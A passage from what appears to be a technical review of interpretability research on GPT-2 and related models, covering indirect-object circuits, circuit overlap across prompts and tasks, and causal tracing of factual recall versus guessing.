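Miller and colleagues also found that the score varies widely between prompts and reaches tens of thousands of percent on a few. The score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so it becomes extreme when the full model's is close to zero. This should happen more often when Mary is repeated, because the model's preference is weaker and reverses on some prompts. The two logit differences are therefore more informative than their ratio on these variants. Keeping the duplicate token and induction heads active at every mention of a name would test S2 Hacking directly. If the restriction to S2 explains the circuit's whole advantage,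 its logit difference should then fall to about that of the full model.

### "Mary Park" and "Cedar Park"

In August 2026, a contributor to an online forum described a way to repeat the indirect object without adding a sentence. The templates resemble "Later, John and Mary went to [NAME] Park. John gave a drink to", with either "Mary" or an unrelated word such as "Cedar" in the slot. Eight templates and 16 pairs of single-token names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts. These are closer to minimal pairs than prompts with an added sentence, since only one word changes and John occurs twice in both versions. The experiment has not been peer-reviewed. It includes no patching, so its only evidence about the model's internal parts is attention patterns.

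"Mary Park" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. The share of prompts on which the model gave Mary a higher logit than John fell from 95.4% to 94.5%, or by about one prompt in 128. The mean drop differs significantly from zero (p = 0.0024). Its standard 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.38, but that calculation treats the 128 pairs as independent, which is doubtful with eight templates. The drops had a standard deviation of 0.84, so if they are roughly normally distributed, "Mary Park" raised the logit difference in about four pairs out of ten.

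Even in the control condition, GPT-2 small did somewhat worse than usual, preferring the wrong name on 4.6% of the "Cedar Park" prompts. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports that the model did so on only 1.348% of the BABA prompts that the original templates and word lists allow, about 9 million prompts. The new templates or the particular names may be harder. This matters less for the paired comparison, because both prompts share the same template and names.

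The attention patterns suggest that the model detects the repetition but mostly does not use it. The duplicate token heads put an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57 on the first "Mary" when attending from "Mary" in "Mary Park", and almost none when attending from "Cedar". But the S-inhibition heads mostly continued to attend to S2. One did not change at all, and two shifted noticeably towards "Mary Park" but still attended more to S2 on average.

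Another model, Pythia-160M, provides evidence that detecting a repeated name and suppressing it are separate steps. *Detection Without Suppression* follows the model through training, during which its IOI accuracy falls below chance and then recovers. When accuracy was 41%, a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal values) could tell with 99% accuracy whether the name at S2 was a repetition. The same kind of probe already reached about 89% on the untrained model, so the patching results are better evidence. During the dip, replacing S2 with a name that had not occurred before raised the logit difference by 0.94, which means the repetition had been favouring the wrong name. After the recovery, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 4.13, so the repetition was by then counting against the wrong name.

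### Why the drops differ

In all three experiments, the prompts mention the indirect object a second time and the model usually still prefers it. The size of the effect differs by a factor of ten across the experiments.

| Second mention of the indirect object | Compared with | Drop in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| In a sentence of its own ("Mary had a good day") | Standard prompts | 2.3 |
| DoubleIO | Standard prompts | 1.4 |
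| In a place name ("Mary Park") | "Cedar Park" | 0.2 |

The obvious candidate explanation is the name's role in the sentence. In "Mary had a good day", "Mary" refers to a person and is the subject of a clause, like "John" in "John gave a drink to". In "Mary Park", it is part of a place name. If the S-inhibition heads attend mainly to names in subject position, they would attend to "Mary" in the added sentence but only weakly in the place name, which matches the attention patterns in both experiments. GPT-2 would then be using a rule between the two, in which repetition counts mainly for names that look like subjects.

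Distance is a less plausible explanation. The second "Mary" comes six tokens before "John" in "Mary had a good day. John" but only three before it in "Mary Park. John". If a repeated name interfered more when it was closer to S2, "Mary Park" would have produced the larger drop.

The place-name prompts may contain their own confound, at least in templates like the one above. The prompt ends in "to", and it also contains "went to Mary Park". At the final "to", an induction head could attend to the "Mary" that followed the earlier "to" and raise that name's score. With "Cedar Park", the same copying would raise the score of "Cedar", which does not affect the difference between Mary and John. The small drop could therefore be a larger loss from the repetition, partly offset by a gain from this copying. Replacing "went to" with "visited" would remove the matching sequence and show whether the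 drop grows.

Some of the differences in the table may not reflect sentence role. The added sentences and DoubleIO both repeat the indirect object once, but their effects in the same model differ by 0.9, about four times the "Mary Park" effect. With differences this large between wordings, it is risky to attribute the gap between any two rows to one feature.

The model may also identify the indirect object partly by its place in the opening phrase. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* reports that, in BABA prompts, four heads mark the indirect object as the "second item in a parallel pair", and that head 9.9 then uses this feature to attend to it. A later "Mary" in a place name does not change which name came second in "John and Mary". Some of the evidence for the correct answer would therefore remain after the repetition, which may be why the model still prefers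 Mary in most prompts. The feature is not enough on its own, since the model also needs information from the last clause to identify the second item as the correct answer.

Prompts that vary role and repetition separately would give a clearer answer. An experimenter could insert a sentence with two names and change only who they are:

- "Mary thanked Kate." Mary is repeated and is the subject.
- "Kate thanked Mary." Mary is repeated but is the object.
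- "Kate thanked Anna." Mary is not repeated.

With single-token names, the three prompts have the same length and grammar, and "John" occurs twice in each. If repetition alone lowers the logit difference, the first two prompts should lower it about equally relative to the third. If the role of the repeated name matters, the first should lower it more than the second. The first two also differ in how close "Mary" is to the final clause, so the experimenter would have to vary that distance as well.

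In the added-sentence and place-name prompts, as in the original ones, the subject's name is always the last name before the end. A model that merely avoided the most recent name would favour "Mary" in all of them. The prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John, who had thanked Mary, gave a drink to" breaks this pattern because Mary is now the most recent name, while John still gives the drink.

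## Name order and wording: does one task have one circuit?

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by averaging over all their prompts, which mixed both name orders and 15 wordings. Such an average produces a single circuit whether the model uses one mechanism for every prompt or different mechanisms for different prompts. Balancing name order and wording keeps them from being confounded with the target factor, but it doesn't show whether the mechanism changes with them.

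Later comparisons of circuits across prompts seem to contradict each other. In one, the circuits for two groups of templates for the same task had almost nothing in common. In another, the circuits for two different tasks shared most of their attention heads.

### Measuring overlap

Researchers call a circuit's components its nodes and the connections between them its edges. The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of items they share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. For two sets of edges, E1 and E2,

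J = |E1 ∩ E2| / |E1 ∪ E2|.

If one circuit has the edges a, b, c and d and another has c, d, e and f, they share two of six distinct edges, so J = 2/6 = 0.33. The index is below 0.5 even though each circuit shares half of its edges with the other. With more than two circuits, researchers calculate J for every pair (the pairwise Jaccard index) and usually report the mean.

Two circuits can share all their nodes but none of their edges. Suppose both contain the heads A, B, C and D. In one circuit, A sends information to C and B sends it to D, while in the other, A sends it to D and B sends it to C. The index is 4/4 = 1 for nodes and 0/4 = 0 for edges.

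### One circuit per prompt

The study *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* compares individual prompts, using a method that traces a circuit backwards from the answer:

1. Start with the components that directly raise the score of the correct name.
2. For each attention head among them, split the residual stream it reads into the contributions of earlier components, and split each contribution into separate directions that the head responds to.
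3. Remove the most influential pieces one at a time until the head's attention to the chosen token falls below a threshold. The removed pieces are the head's input signals.
4. Repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals.

The method needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. The researchers generated 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of two name orders and 15 wordings, and traced all those the model answered correctly. They then clustered the circuits by similarity, without using name order or wording as inputs.

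In GPT-2 small, the circuits split into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear grouping by wording inside either. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters that followed wording, with little sign of name order. In Gemma-2 2B, ABBA and BABA circuits tended to separate, but several clusters mixed both orders and several wordings. Circuits from single prompts are noisy, but noise alone would not group them by template.

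Prompts can fall into two clusters even when the model solves them in much the same way. The researchers compared a Pythia prompt in which two people "were working at the store" with one in which they "were commuting to the station", both in BABA order. Most of the heads and signals matched. One difference came from "commuting to", which adds a second "to" to the prompt. Head 4.5 responded to the repeated name in both prompts, but in the second it also responded to the repeated "to". The researchers suggest that this helps the model recognize which "to" introduces the indirect object. If so, the model uses much the same mechanism for both prompts, with an extra step in the second to handle incidental wording.

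### What reaches head 9.9

In GPT-2 small, name mover head 9.9 is part of the circuit for both name orders, ABBA and BABA. It attends from END to the indirect object in both, but different signals direct it there. The researchers added up the signals that the head reads at END in each order and compared the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between the two orders was negative. It was close to zero for the signals that the head reads at the words it can attend to.

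These figures compare one representative prompt from each cluster. In the BABA prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", head 9.9 relies on the "second item in a parallel pair" feature described earlier. Head 8.6 writes this feature at the final "to", and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because "Kelly" carries it too. In ABBA order the indirect object comes first, so head 9.9 cannot use this feature to locate it. The ABBA signals have vaguer labels, such as "structural or sequence-completing token".

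A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote all of these labels. For each signal, the researchers gave it passages in which the signal was strong and asked what they had in common. The published examples for the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 come mostly from program code and mathematics, and include pairs of variables such as "ballX" and "ballY". "Second item in a pair" is a reasonable summary of those passages, but applying it to Kelly is a further inference.

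The study also includes a larger check on such labels, in which a second language model judges whether passages fit a label. The signal is strong in half of the passages, and the other half are random. For GPT-2 small, the median accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and 63% of the signals passed a statistical test against chance. But those labels came from a different model, and the ones in the ABBA and BABA comparison did not go through the full procedure. The researchers call their interpretations "suggestive but not conclusive", which seems right. Kissane and colleagues add some independent support, since they found by another method that GPT-2 small records whether a repeated name came before or after "and".

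The two representatives are also not a minimal pair. The ABBA prompt is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". It differs from the BABA prompt in names, place, object and wording as well as name order. Wording is an unlikely cause of the difference at head 9.9, because GPT-2's clusters did not group prompts by wording. A cleaner test would keep "Jack gave a basketball to" and change only "Jack and Kelly" to "Kelly and Jack" in the opening clause. The correct answer is "Kelly" in both versions.

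### Resampling and rephrasing

Circuits can also differ because of which prompts a researcher happened to draw. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. Patching an edge on one prompt gives the edge's importance for that prompt. The researcher averages these values over many prompts and keeps the highest-ranking edges, so a small change in the averages can move edges in or out of the circuit.

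Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact importance of every edge in GPT-2 small for individual IOI prompts, and found that it varied widely between prompts from the same generator. Calculating exact values is slow, so most searches use an approximation, which adds its own error. To measure the effect on whole circuits, they drew 100 bootstrap samples (random draws from the original prompts, with repeats allowed) and ran the entire search on each. They also tried new prompts, paraphrases and different search settings.

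The experiments covered GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, subject-verb agreement and greater-than. In the greater-than task, a model must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a number above 45. Small changes to the data or the settings often led to very different circuits. The researchers did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which they considered too simple.

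Wu and colleagues build on this work by separating two of its sources of variation. Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when the researcher draws new prompts from the same distribution, and rephrasing variance is the change when the researcher rewords the task.

They reduced resampling variance with a better approximation. Both their method (CEAP) and the standard one (EAP-IG) move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in small steps, and at each step they record how sensitive the output is to an edge's value. EAP-IG averages these sensitivities and multiplies the result by the total change in the edge's value. CEAP multiplies each sensitivity by the change in that step.

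Suppose the output's sensitivity to an edge is 3 during the first half of the steps, when the edge's value does not change, and 0 during the second half, when the value rises by 2. EAP-IG multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change, which gives the edge a score of 1.5 × 2 = 3. CEAP multiplies sensitivity by change within each half and adds the results, which gives 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. CEAP's score is better because the edge's value changed only when it had no effect on the output.

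To test the methods, they started with about 10,000 prompts for each of the same three tasks and drew four sets of 1,000. They searched for circuits separately for different templates, then compared the circuits from all six pairs of sets. Across four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, the circuits CEAP found overlapped with each other at least as much as those EAP-IG found, and often more.

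To measure rephrasing variance, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a mixture of templates and found a circuit for each prompt. The agreement circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and almost not at all between groups. They report that circuits also depended on the template for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

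Some of this evidence is weaker than the agreement result. The researchers wanted circuits whose effect on the output was, on average, within 20% of the full model's. For IOI in GPT-2 small, even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, did not meet that standard. For greater-than, they list only one sentence frame, so it is unclear what differences in wording the circuits could reflect.

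The agreement templates differ in wording and also in the position of the noun whose number changes. Six of the 15 end with that noun, as in "The teachers the parent". The model predicts the verb at the noun itself, so no attention head has to move the noun's number. In the other nine, more words follow the noun, as in "The senators like to watch television shows and", and attention heads have to move its number to the final word. If the two groups follow this division, the near-zero overlap may reflect the position of the noun more than the phrasing. Comparing only templates with the same number of words after the noun would help separate the two explanations.

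Wu and colleagues apply the circuit from one of these two sentences to the other. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and share 164 of the 1,302 edges found in either, a Jaccard index of 0.126. On "The teachers the parent", the full model gives the correct verb forms a total probability 0.12 higher than the wrong ones. The sentence's own circuit gives a difference of 0.07, while the circuit from the "senators" sentence gives −0.22.

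They conclude that the borrowed circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction, but the figures do not establish this. In their procedure, every edge outside the circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, here "The teachers the parents". The model should already prefer the other verb form on that prompt, so the difference should start out negative. A circuit that carried no information about the noun would leave the difference at that starting value. They do not report this value, so the −0.22 shows only that the circuit failed to produce the right preference.

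### The same heads in different prompts and tasks

There is also good evidence that models reuse components. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), who described S2 Hacking in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also ran new circuit searches on DoubleIO and TripleIO, the prompts that repeat the correct name. Both resulting circuits contain the same 26 heads as the original and keep all 110 of its edges. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 edges, giving a Jaccard index for edges of 110/120 = 0.92, and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, giving 110/130 = 0.85.

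The search began with the original circuit and tested additions to it, which favours a high overlap. However, Nainani and colleagues also patched connections throughout the model and found that the same groups of heads had the largest effects, so the starting point does not explain the whole result. The additional edges run from the later mentions of "Mary" to heads that already process the second "John". Nainani and colleagues count these edges as new because they treat a connection at another token as a separate edge.

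In the same study, both the full model and the new circuit did better on DoubleIO prompts when the indirect object came first. Head 2.2 mostly attended to the name that appeared first, and the researchers propose it as a place where the model chooses between the two repeated names. The shared heads can therefore handle both name orders while responding differently to each.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task that looks quite different. GPT-2 Medium is given one solved example, then a description of a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and has to name the colour of the pencil. Both tasks require the model to copy one of several words from the prompt, and in both a repeated word ("John" or "pencil") helps determine which one.

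Merullo and colleagues took the most important 2% of heads at each stage and found 25 that both tasks used, four that only IOI used and three that only the colour task used. The Jaccard index is 25/32 = 0.78. Of the four IOI-only heads, three are inhibition heads, which steer the model away from the repeated name, and one lowers that name's score. The three heads specific to the colour task steer the model towards the right colour.

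The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they attended to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones, and patching them slightly improved the model's answers. When the researchers made the four IOI heads act as they do in IOI, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This intervention is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 78%, because two tasks could use the same heads for different purposes.

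### How both results can hold

| Comparison | Items compared | Each circuit based on | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI with DoubleIO and TripleIO (Nainani and colleagues) | Heads | Many prompts | 1.00 in both cases |
| The same circuits | Edges | Many prompts | 0.92 and 0.85 |
| IOI with the colour task (Merullo and colleagues) | Heads | Many prompts | 0.78 |
| Two groups of agreement templates (Wu and colleagues) | Edges | One prompt | Almost zero |
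| IOI in ABBA and BABA order (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*) | Signals | One prompt | Two separate clusters |

The studies that report the most reuse compare heads, and those that report the most difference compare edges or signals. The prompt-specific study gives the best evidence that the level of comparison matters, because it compared the same circuits at all three levels. The templates were easier to tell apart by edges than by nodes, and easiest by signals. Similarly, in its experiment with mGPT, a multilingual model, IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese used mostly the same components, but a comparison of their signals grouped the circuits first by name order and then by language.

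Finer units also make trivial mismatches more likely. By the study's count, GPT-2 small has 156 possible nodes, 10,296 possible edges and 658,944 possible combinations of an edge and a direction. A signal just below the threshold on one prompt and just above it on another counts as a complete mismatch, even if its strength hardly changed.

Averaging over prompts can hide differences between them. Suppose edge p has an importance of 1 on ABBA prompts and 0 on BABA prompts, and edge q has the reverse. In a balanced set, each averages 0.5. A cutoff of 0.4 puts both edges in the circuit, although no single prompt uses both, while a cutoff of 0.6 excludes both. An edge that helps by 1 in one order and hurts by 1 in the other averages zero, so any positive cutoff excludes it. A model could therefore have one stable average circuit but use a different circuit for each name order.

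The cutoff also determines how much overlap to expect by chance. If two circuits each contain a random fraction f of all edges, their Jaccard index will be about f / (2 − f). For circuits with 20% of the edges, this is 0.11, and for circuits with 5%, it is 0.03. At about 30,000 edges in total, the two agreement circuits above would share around 18 edges by chance, but they share 164. An index of 0.126 is low, but it is about ten times the chance level. (Some edges may matter for almost any prompt, so random selection is a lenient standard.)

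### Templates or tasks

Because of these differences, an earlier version of the prompt-specific study proposed analysing circuits by template instead of by task, according to Wu and colleagues. The 2026 version presents single-prompt circuits as practical units of analysis, which researchers can then group into families.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express it in countless templates. If they are right, an intervention that works on the tested prompts may fail on new wording. They also examined whether training a model with most of its weights set to zero makes it use one circuit for all templates. In models trained on program code, the average circuit overlap between templates for one task rose from 0.36 to 0.45 as the number of nonzero weights fell. But overlap between different tasks rose too,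 so the sparser models may have used the same components for more purposes. Two ordinary models had overlaps of 0.39 and 0.42 on that task, within that range, which also gives little reason to think that sparsity solves the problem.

The argument from countless templates seems too strong, because many templates can share a circuit. In GPT-2 small, 30 combinations of order and wording produced two main clusters for IOI, and the agreement templates formed two groups. If the number of groups stays small as researchers add templates, they could describe a task with a few circuits and a rule for which prompts use each one. For IOI in GPT-2 small, that rule might be name order. This approach looks less promising for Pythia, which produced many clusters, and nobody has found a simple rule for Gemma.

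Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to predict which templates will share a circuit. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. That definition would make "one task, one circuit" true by definition, so the claim would be informative only if researchers could predict a prompt's task from its text.

Low overlap also does not prove that two circuits work differently, because a model may have several heads that do the same job. A more direct test would be to find a circuit on ABBA prompts, measure how well it reproduces the model's behaviour on BABA prompts, and then do the reverse. An effect like S2 Hacking could inflate this result too.

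## Factual recall: correct answers reached without knowing the fact

An IOI prompt contains its own answer, because "Mary" appears earlier in the sentence. To complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to use something it learned in training. Two influential studies, from 2022 and 2023, traced how GPT models do this. Both analysed only prompts the model completed correctly, on the assumption that a correct answer shows the model recalled the fact.

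That assumption is doubtful, because a model that has learned nothing about Astrid Lindgren could still guess from her Swedish-sounding name that she was born in Sweden. A set of correct answers may therefore mix recalled facts with educated guesses, and an average over the set does not show which of the two a mechanism explains.

### Where GPT-2 XL seemed to store facts

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a form of activation patching called causal tracing. To make the corrupted prompt, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject's tokens, such as "The Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell what the subject is. The total effect is the resulting fall in the probability of the right answer, "Seattle". The indirect effect of an internal value is how much that probability rises when the experimenter restores that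 one value to what it was on the original prompt. Meng and colleagues averaged both effects over 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the mean probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%.

Restoring late values at the end of the prompt recovered much of the lost probability, as expected so close to the output. More surprisingly, restoring values at the last token of the subject's name also helped. Restoring the outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers there raised the probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, about a third of the total effect, with the peak in the middle layers. Restoring attention outputs at the same token raised it by only 1.6 points. Meng and colleagues inferred that these MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output memorized properties of it, which attention later copies to the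 end of the prompt.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how the information then travels. It used attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions within a window of layers. In GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention in earlier layers to the other words, which express the relation ("is in downtown"), lowered it by 35% to 45%.

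They concluded that recall has three steps. Early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject at its last token, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the attribute the relation specifies. On 68% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the final answer was already the token ranked highest by the attention output of at least one layer.

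Both studies took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues had built to test methods for editing facts in a model. Its facts and sentence templates come from ParaRel, a collection of facts with several phrasings for each relation. To find facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, Meng and colleagues had it continue the templates and kept each text in which the right answer appeared before any other capitalized word. They used everything before the answer as the prompt. Geva and colleagues used the same procedure and got 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. Neither group checked how the models had reached their answers.

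### Three ways to guess correctly

By then, researchers had described three such shortcuts in an older kind of model. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) reported that BERT, a Google model that fills in masked words, held about as much relational knowledge as a database extracted automatically from text. The paper's test questions, known as LAMA, are sentences with a blank to fill in, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___."

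Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, compared BERT to a quiz contestant who correctly says that the actor Jean Marais spoke French, but then answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT gave exactly these two answers. To remove questions that a model could answer from the name alone, they built two filters:

- The overlap filter deletes a question if the answer is part of the subject's name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
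- The person-name filter asks BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language:" and does the same for "Marais". If the right answer is among the top three for either name, the filter deletes the question. It removed 58% of the questions about native languages.

After the deletions, the smaller version of BERT answered 20.2% of the questions correctly, down from 29.2%. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT that received a vector representing the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia, in place of the name. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, so the deleted questions were easier mainly for a model that was given the names. This makes it unlikely that they were easier simply because they were about better-known subjects.

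The third shortcut is to guess the answer from the sentence frame. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) masked the subject as well as the answer, so that BERT had to fill both blanks in "[blank] was born in [blank]". In more than half of the relations, the predictions with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. A model that relies on the frame may answer "London" to "was born in" whoever the sentence is about, and it will often be right on a dataset with many people born in London.

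Cao and colleagues then wrote a new set of questions in which every answer was equally common. The five most common answers to each relation covered 48% of the LAMA questions but only 8% of the new ones. BERT barely adjusted, and its five favourite answers made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on the new set. Its precision fell from 30% to 16%. (Some of this fall may have another cause, because a set with equally common answers contains more obscure places.)

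On the LAMA questions about where a person worked, BERT was right 11% of the time with the frame "x used to work in y" and 40% of the time with "x was born in y". The second frame expresses the wrong relation, but BERT's default answers to it happen to match the dataset better.

Some of Meng and colleagues' examples suggest that GPT-2 XL uses similar cues. In one, the prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depended mainly on the word "Madame". In another, no part of the subject's name was decisive, and the model seemed to use the word "performing" in the prompt to predict that the subject played the piano.

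Causal tracing cannot separate recall from a guess based on the name. Noise on the subject hides both who the person is and what the name sounds like, so restoring an activation could bring back either kind of information. The name is therefore a nuisance factor that the noise removes along with the target factor, which is whether the model knows the fact. The model can still make the same guess from the frame, however, because the noise leaves the frame intact.

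### How many of the correct answers could be guesses

In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly. They adapted the overlap and name filters from Poerner and colleagues. Based on findings by Cao and colleagues, they also added a frame filter, which replaces the subject with "He", "She" or "It" and checks whether the answer is still among the model's ten most likely tokens.

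The filters flagged 510 prompts: 335 for the frame only, 155 for the name only and 20 for both. They flagged none for overlap between subject and answer. One prompt flagged for the name was "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of", which GPT-2 XL completed with "Italy".

They also estimated which facts the model was likely to have memorized, using the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page in 2019. Earlier research had found that models know more about popular subjects. About 365 prompts concerned subjects with a score below 1,000 views, which Saynova and colleagues consider unlikely to have been memorized. The two counts overlap:

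| | Below 1,000 views | Above 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a cue | 172 | 338 |
| Not flagged | 193 | 478 |

These add up to 1,181 because the other 28 prompts, none of them flagged, are missing from the page-view counts. Only 478 of the 1,209 prompts (40%) pass both tests.

A flag shows that the model could have guessed the answer, but the model may still have recalled it. GPT-2 XL may well know the nationality of a famous Italian whose name also sounds Italian, so it could have recalled the answers to many of the 338 flagged prompts about popular subjects. The 478 are uncertain too, because the filters miss some cues and because one prompt per fact is not enough to check whether the model gives the same answer when the wording changes.

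Letting the model write part of the prompt caused further problems. In the prompt "[X] professionally plays the sport of ice", the model had added "ice" before answering "hockey". Eight prompts contain "not", so the right word makes the statement false. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject raised the probability of the answer, and the frame filter had flagged 18 of those. This fits the expectation that guesses based on the frame do not depend on the subject.

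### Sorting prompts by how the model reached its answer

Instead of trying to repair CounterFact, Saynova and colleagues built new datasets called PRISM. They sort predictions by three criteria:

1. **Fact completion.** The prompt expresses an incomplete fact, and the prediction is the right type of thing, such as a place after "was born in".
2. **Confidence.** The prediction is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. A prediction that reaches the top three for only one paraphrase counts as unconfident.
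3. **No reliance on heuristics.** A heuristic here is a rule of thumb, such as guessing a country from a name. The researchers use the three filters together with the page-view estimate to judge whether the model relied on one.

The criteria define four scenarios. The examples below are from GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | How the researchers found prompts | Example and prediction | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
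| Generic language modelling | Cut Wikipedia sentences before an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in": "the" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Took real subjects with few page views and kept unconfident predictions | "Joseph Clay was originally from": "Ohio" (he was from Philadelphia) | 3,282 |
| Heuristics recall | Invented subjects with a name generator and kept confident predictions that matched exactly one kind of cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": "Japan" | 8,352 |
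| Exact fact recall | Took real subjects with many page views and kept confident, correct predictions with no detected cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": "Singapore" | 1,322 |

Invented subjects are good for isolating heuristics, since no model can have memorized a fact about a person who does not exist. The researchers also searched Wikidata, a public database, to make sure that no real subject had the same name. They set strict thresholds that exclude many prompts because they wanted a clean sample of each scenario rather than a label for every prediction.

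Models differ in what they know and which cues they respond to, so GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B each have their own dataset. GPT-2 XL's 1,322 exact-recall prompts cover only 191 facts, with an average of about seven phrasings per fact, so they provide much less evidence than 1,322 independent prompts would. Llama 2 7B's exact-recall prompts cover 580 facts.

The four sets are far from minimal pairs. The exact-recall subjects are real and fairly well known, the guesswork subjects are obscure, and many of the invented names come from a fantasy-name generator. The sets therefore differ in name familiarity and probably in token count, as well as in whether the model knows the fact.

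### Causal tracing in each scenario

Saynova and colleagues repeated the causal tracing on 1,000 prompts from each scenario. They divided each indirect effect by the prompt's total effect so that high-probability prompts would not count for more than low-probability ones.

Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token, as Meng and colleagues had reported. In generic language modelling, those layers had no critical role, and the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. The late layers were also decisive for guesswork. Heuristics recall had no decisive position, although the subject's last token mattered more than in generic text. The results for both Llama 2 models support the same conclusions.

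The researchers then combined 330 exact-recall prompts, 340 heuristics prompts and 330 guesswork prompts. The average over this mixture again showed the middle-layer peak, even though 67% of the prompts came from scenarios that do not clearly show it on their own.

Suppose, for example, that a set contains one recalled fact and two guesses. Noise lowers the probability of the recalled answer from 60% to 10%, and restoring the middle-layer MLPs raises it to 35%. For each guess, noise lowers the probability from 6% to 2%, and restoring the same layers has no effect. The average recovery is (25 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 8 percentage points, which looks like a general effect. Dividing each prompt's recovery by its total effect, the drop caused by noise, gives an average of (0.5 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.17. This gives every prompt equal weight, but the average still doesn't show that two of the three had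 no recovery. In the actual mixture, the peak was also stronger before dividing than after.

This shows that the average Meng and colleagues reported could have come from such a mixture, though Saynova and colleagues do not claim it proves that CounterFact is one. To learn more from such an average, a researcher would need to look at the spread of results across prompts, or at least compare the results with and without the division.

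These results strengthen the storage claim for facts the model recalls. Saynova and colleagues chose the exact-recall prompts without looking inside the model, and the peak was clearer on them than in the mixture. The peak was absent on generic text, which serves as a negative control because it needs no stored fact about the subject. The results also count against extending the claim to every correct completion. Neither the guesswork set nor the invented-subject set consists of correct guesses, since the first includes wrong answers and the second has no right answers. But a correct guess presumably comes from the same process as a wrong one.

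The peak might come from the model recognizing a familiar subject rather than retrieving the particular fact, because only the exact-recall set selects for well-known subjects. Geva and colleagues found that the model gathers many attributes of a subject at the subject's last token, which would fit either explanation. One could test this by comparing a fact the model knows about a subject with one it has to guess about the same subject.

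The tracing results for individual prompts also overlap between scenarios. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier to identify the scenario from these results. It was right for 73% to 78% of held-out prompts, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. For GPT-2 XL, it recognized 180 of 250 exact-recall prompts and misclassified 52 as heuristics prompts. It might also have used incidental differences between the prompt sets, such as the unusual names.

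### Blocking attention in each scenario

The attention-knockout experiments on GPT-2 XL show how much Geva and colleagues' account depends on the mixture. Each figure is the largest drop in the prediction's probability when the last position cannot attend to the words in question.

| Prompts | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct completions (Geva and colleagues) | 60% | 35–45% |
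| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | almost none | 20% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

For exact recall, the subject matters more than Geva and colleagues found, and the other words in the prompt matter much less. The reverse is true for guesswork. This makes sense because a model that has learned little about Joseph Clay has to rely on "was originally from" to produce a plausible place.

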